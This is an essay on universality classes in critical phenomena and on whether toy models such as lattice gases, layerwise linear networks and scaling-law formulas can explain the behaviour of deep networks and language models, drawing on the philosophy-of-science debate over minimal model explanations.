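In a closed vessel, liquid water can coexist with its vapour, which is less dense. As the temperature rises, the two densities approach each other, and at the critical temperature, 647 kelvin, the difference disappears. Just below that temperature, the difference is proportional to ε^β, where ε is the fractional distance from the critical temperature and β is an exponent.

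Carbon dioxide has a very different critical point, at 304 kelvin and 7.2 megapascals, but the same β. *Universality and RG Explanations* (Batterman, 2017) describes a 1945 graph on which the curves for eight fluids coincide once each density and temperature is divided by its critical value. Magnets follow the same law, with magnetisation in place of the difference in density. So does the Ising model, a toy magnet consisting of a grid of arrows, called spins, that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. Batterman's table lists β as 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon and 0.315 for the three-dimensional Ising model, values that agree within the experimental error of the time.

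Near its critical point, a fluid contains droplets of liquid inside bubbles of vapour inside larger droplets, over a huge range of sizes. It therefore looks much the same when described more coarsely. The physicist Leo Kadanoff turned this into a procedure. It divides a grid of 81 spins, for example, into nine blocks of nine and replaces each block with one spin that points the way most of the nine did. It then shrinks the new grid to the old spacing, calculates how strongly the new spins affect one another, and repeats these steps.

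Suppose each repetition halves some difference between the forces in two materials. After ten repetitions, only about a thousandth of the difference remains. The two materials end up with the same description, called a fixed point because further repetition leaves it unchanged. The exponent depends only on how the procedure behaves near that point, not on the original forces. If each repetition multiplies ε by 8 and the magnetisation by 2, the magnetisation must be proportional to ε^(1/3), because 8^(1/3) = 2. Systems that approach the same fixed point form a universality class.

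The exponent does depend on the number of dimensions, and is 1/8 in a two-dimensional Ising model. It also depends on the symmetry of the ordered state, such as whether spins can point in two directions or in any direction. The critical temperature differs between materials even within a class.

Matching exponents can mislead researchers about which systems belong to the same class. Batterman lists an exponent of 0.359 for the transition at which liquid helium becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction, and places it in the same class as ordinary fluids. Physicists now assign it to a different class because its ordered state has a different symmetry. More precise exponents are about 0.35 for helium and 0.33 for ordinary fluids, but older measurements were not precise enough to show the difference.

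### The dispute over minimal models

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, use universality to defend models that look nothing like their targets. Their main example is the lattice gas, in which particles move between the points of a hexagonal grid according to simple rules. After averaging over many particles, the flow through a pipe has the same parabolic profile as the flow of a real fluid, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls. Their argument has four steps:

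1. Fluids made of very different molecules flow alike at large scales, and the lattice gas flows like them.
2. Repeated coarse-graining shows that most differences between these systems do not affect the flow. The features that matter are local interactions, conservation laws and symmetry.
3. Real fluids and the lattice gas therefore belong to one universality class.
4. So researchers can use the lattice gas to understand real fluids, and what makes it explanatory is the demonstration in step 2, not the features it shares with them.

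The last step conflicts with accounts such as Craver's, in which a model explains a phenomenon by representing its real mechanism. Lange (2015) raises three objections to the argument in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”*.

One objection is that belonging to the same universality class as water cannot by itself make the lattice gas explain water's behaviour. If it could, water would also explain the lattice gas, since both belong to the class, but scientists do not explain a simple model's behaviour by pointing to a messy real system.

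Lange also argues that reaching the same fixed point is itself a feature the two systems share. If this explains their behaviour, the model explains through a shared feature after all, and step 4 contradicts itself.

Finally, Lange objects to the demand that an explanation say why the shared features are necessary and why such different systems have them. He replies that a symmetry can explain how a fluid flows even if nobody knows why the fluid has that symmetry, so an explanation can be complete and still raise a further question.

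*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice by reinterpreting their question as why many different systems flow alike, rather than why water flows as it does. The coarse-graining argument explains this similarity, and water and the lattice gas are both instances of it. This answers the objection about direction, but it means the lattice gas no longer explains water by itself.

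Batterman accepts that a good minimal model shares the most important features of its target, but asks why those features are the important ones. The question is fair, although Lange seems right that membership in a class is itself a shared feature. For deep learning, it matters more that both sides ask for evidence beyond a matching curve. Lange's view requires a researcher to show that the target network has the features that produce the toy model's behaviour, while Batterman and Rice's requires showing that the network belongs to the toy model's class. Without that evidence, the match might be only a "helpful coincidence", as *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* puts it.

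### Testing whether a network belongs

Researchers have no generally accepted version of Kadanoff's procedure for neural networks, but they can borrow a test from the same work. Kadanoff imagined gradually changing one system into another, for example by strengthening the interaction between more distant spins from zero until it equals that between neighbours. If every system along the way belongs to the same class, the change stretches or shrinks the axes of the graph but leaves the form of the curve unchanged.

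Barkeshli and colleagues' series of texts, from word pairs to real web pages, works roughly like such a dial. Along the series, the exponent for parameters roughly halved, while the exponent for data hardly changed. Whether two systems belong together can therefore depend on the phenomenon. For small transformers, the simplest text seems to be a poor stand-in for real text in questions about model size, but a better one in questions about the amount of data.

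A steady exponent does not show that the mechanism stayed the same. In the softmax toy model, adding weight decay left the exponent near 1/3 even though the scores almost stopped growing. To check the mechanism, researchers would need to repeat an intervention, such as freezing the scores, at several values of the parameter being varied. In physics, the fixed point explains why the exponent stays the same. Without such a theory, researchers can establish only that the exponent stayed the same over the range they tested.

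### Solving layerwise linear models first

Nam and colleagues want new studies to prioritize layerwise linear models, which have several layers but no non-linear activations. The two-weight model of plateaus is one example. In these models, as in deep networks, layers speed up or slow down one another's learning. They argue that this interaction explains much of what seems mysterious in deep networks, and they apply the idea to emergent abilities, grokking, lazy and rich training, and neural collapse.

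Neural collapse is the tendency of a trained classifier to represent all images of a class almost identically in its last hidden layer. In a ResNet18 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, these representations end up lying along ten directions, although the layer could use many more. The layerwise explanation uses a matrix version of the rule that a² − b² never changes. If both layers start with small weights, W₁ᵀW₁ − W₂W₂ᵀ starts near zero and stays there, so the layers must have the same number of active directions. The second layer has ten outputs, so both layers can use at most ten directions. Nam and colleagues call this derivation non-rigorous and expect it to hold only approximately in networks with non-linear activations.

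In Nam and colleagues' account, training is lazy, meaning that the weights hardly change, when the initial weights are large relative to the target. Their account can be illustrated with two pairs of weights whose products start at 1 and −1 and are trained to sum to a target S. The first product grows by the same factor as the second shrinks. If S = 0.1, the products end at about 1.05 and −0.95, so the weights have hardly changed. If S = 10, they end at about 10.1 and −0.1, so nearly all of the sum comes from the pair that started with the right sign. Nam and colleagues infer that making the initial weights smaller relative to the target should remove the delay in grokking. Kumar and colleagues did remove the delay by scaling down a network's output, although laziness did not fully explain the delay in their transformer.

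Nam and colleagues acknowledge that some phenomena may require non-linear activations. The layerwise explanation would fail for any such phenomenon, but their research strategy would not necessarily fail, because it gives layerwise models priority only until their limits "are fully explored". Some of those limits are already known. The two-weight model does not predict the order of learning in Rawal and DeWeese's single-output networks, and the model of mixed parities cannot explain how a network finds the relevant bits.

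They ask whether researchers could add non-linearity to a solvable model as a small correction, which could turn the strategy into a sharper test. Consider an activation function that leaves positive values alone and multiplies negative values by s. It is linear when s = 1 and a ReLU when s = 0. If the length of a plateau depends on the initial weights in the same way at every value of s, this non-linearity doesn't matter for explaining that relationship. If the relationship changes as s falls from 1 to 0, the linear model no longer describes it beyond the point where it changes.

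### Language models as a class with fixed exponents

Liu and Gore hypothesize that current language models form a universality class with the fixed exponents of their three-term loss formula, but they note that this still needs verification.

If Liu and Gore are right, researchers should concentrate on the coefficients, which vary with the data and architecture. For a fixed number of parameters, the best ratio of width to depth is c₂/(2c₃), where c₂ and c₃ are the coefficients for width and depth. They estimate this ratio at about 64 for the Chinchilla models. The best number of training tokens per parameter depends on the cube of a ratio between two coefficients, so raising that ratio by 10 per cent raises the best number by about a third.

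Liu and Gore define a class by its exponents, which is looser than the definition in physics, where fluids and magnets share exponents because they share a fixed point. If membership means only having the same exponents, it cannot explain why a model has them. The explanation has to come from the mechanisms they name, which are peaked softmaxes, superposition and the averaging of errors across similar layers.

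Liu and Gore expect the exponents to stay the same in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, and in looped transformers, which reuse the same layers, as long as the three mechanisms remain unchanged. They note that Muon, a newer optimiser, appears to speed up training by a constant factor without changing the exponent much. Clearly different exponents in a large, well-trained model would count against the hypothesis if the model had all three mechanisms, but a model that lacked one could belong to another class.

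That exception is reasonable, but it could excuse almost any unexpected exponent if researchers looked for a missing mechanism only afterwards. They should measure the mechanisms first and decide in advance what counts as well trained, especially since Liu and Gore excluded insufficiently trained models from their fits. If a model instead had the predicted exponents without the mechanisms, the formula would still be useful for prediction, but its explanation would be wrong for that model.

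### What solvable models can support

Simon and colleagues are more cautious about what any one toy model can explain. Because linearised networks do not learn features, they often overestimate how many examples a real network needs. Non-linear toy models each capture part of the learning process, but no framework yet unites them. Simon and colleagues want a mature theory to specify the conditions under which it fails.

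Very wide networks show why those conditions matter. As the network grows, training becomes lazy if the final layer's weights shrink in proportion to 1/√width, but the network can learn features if they shrink in proportion to 1/width. Both are limits of the same architecture, so "the infinitely wide network" could mean more than one toy model. The right choice may also depend on the stage of training. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that the fine-tuning of language models is nearly linearised, so a linearised model could describe fine-tuning well even if it described pretraining badly.

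Solvable models can also disprove general claims about deep learning, whether or not they share a mechanism with larger models such as language models. Simon and colleagues note that any complete theory of deep learning would have to cover the solvable cases too, so a law that fails in one of them is not general. Heckel and Yilmaz's linear model, for example, is a counterexample to the idea that double descent over training time always requires crossing the interpolation threshold.

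### When a fitted curve is enough

How closely a toy model must match its target also depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to predict the loss of a model ten times larger, trained in the same way, can fit a curve to the losses of smaller models and extend it. This can work even if the engineer doesn't know what causes the trend, as long as the cause stays the same. But a change in the training recipe may alter the cause, and the engineer can't detect that from the fitted curve alone.

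For example, a language model that makes a single pass through its training text is trained on new text at every step. The amount of text and the number of steps rise together, so one curve describes both. Suppose the curve implies that halving the part of the loss that falls with training takes eight times as much training. The curve does not show whether this requires eight times as much text or whether eight passes through the same text could be enough.

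Accounts based on the data suggest that new text is necessary. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, a larger sample makes weaker correlations detectable, and repeating a sample does not make it less noisy. In the skill-frequency account, a network needs enough examples of each rare skill. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) likewise treats data rather than computation as the limit, because text on the web grows roughly linearly while the computation available for training grows exponentially.

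Liu and Gore argue that pretraining may be limited by training steps rather than data. They attribute the slow fall in loss to the softmax weakening the gradients, which they say looks like a data scaling law only because training makes a single pass through the text. Once the text is good and varied enough, more steps on the same text could keep lowering the loss.

Experiments with repeated text give each side some support. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises work from 2023 by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which repeating text for up to about four passes was almost as good as using new text. Useful gains continued until about 16 passes and ended at 40. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), repetition at first lowered the loss of models with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens, but after too many passes they overfitted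 and the loss rose. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula cannot describe that rise, because it allows repetition to become less helpful but not harmful. They had left most of their overfitted runs out of the fit.

The loss kept falling during the first few passes without new text, which supports the step-based account. This does not refute the data-based accounts, which concern what a model can learn once it has made good use of its text. Cagnetta and colleagues also usually trained for many passes. The later overfitting counts against the idea that only steps matter, although Liu and Gore could reply that 200 million tokens were not varied enough for a model with more parameters than that.

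The dispute is therefore about how much unique text is enough. Unique data will eventually be the limit if the required amount keeps growing with the model and the length of training, but the number of steps will be the limit if that amount levels off. Researchers could test this by training models of several sizes for the same number of steps on different amounts of unique text, and recording when each loss curve departs from that of a model given only new text.

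The limit on what a model can learn from a fixed dataset may depend on its training objective. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that diffusion language models, which learn to restore corrupted text, learn substantially more from each unique token than models that predict the next token. Counting unique tokens is therefore not enough to find the limit.

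Changing the batch size would test the accounts without repeating any text. Doubling the batch at the same learning rate halves the number of steps for a given amount of text. Liu and Gore's formula predicts that this would make the training part of the loss about 26 per cent larger, while an account based only on the amount of text predicts no change. Larger batches also make the gradients less noisy, so the experiment should start with batches large enough that reducing the noise further has little effect. Liu and Gore suggest that the large batches used for Pythia may partly explain why those models use their data less efficiently.

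### Judging an explanation by its use

Jeffares and van der Schaar judge an explanation by what it contributes beyond the phenomenon it was built to explain. They contrast narrow hypotheses, fitted to one surprising curve after the fact, with broad theories of topics such as generalisation. They argue that two equally accurate explanations can differ in whether they help anyone build better models.

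One example is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could reach the same accuracy if trained alone. Nobody has found a practical way to identify the smaller network in advance, so the hypothesis has not produced the hoped-for savings. But it has influenced methods for removing unneeded weights and for storing weights with fewer digits. Research on grokking similarly led Prieto and colleagues to a more stable alternative to the softmax.

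By this standard, a toy model can be useful without sharing a mechanism with a language model. It might expose an error in a general theory or suggest a method that researchers can test directly. But a useful explanation can be wrong about the cause. The two methods both removed double descent over training time, although the explanations behind them disagree about which part of the network learns late. Jeffares and van der Schaar do not treat usefulness as a substitute for truth, and they also call for falsifiable theories, preregistered experiments and more direct comparison of rival explanations.

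Jeffares and van der Schaar consider the objection that nobody can know in advance which theories will be useful, and reply that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one. That is fair, but such estimates can depend on training practices that later change. Jeffares and van der Schaar regard double descent as unimportant in practice partly because it is generally missing from scaling studies of language models, but developers usually train those models for about one pass over the data. If new text becomes scarce and developers train large models for many passes, the models will come closer to fitting their training data exactly. The causes of the peak in test error, and the kinds of regularisation that remove it, could then matter to developers who can safely ignore them today.
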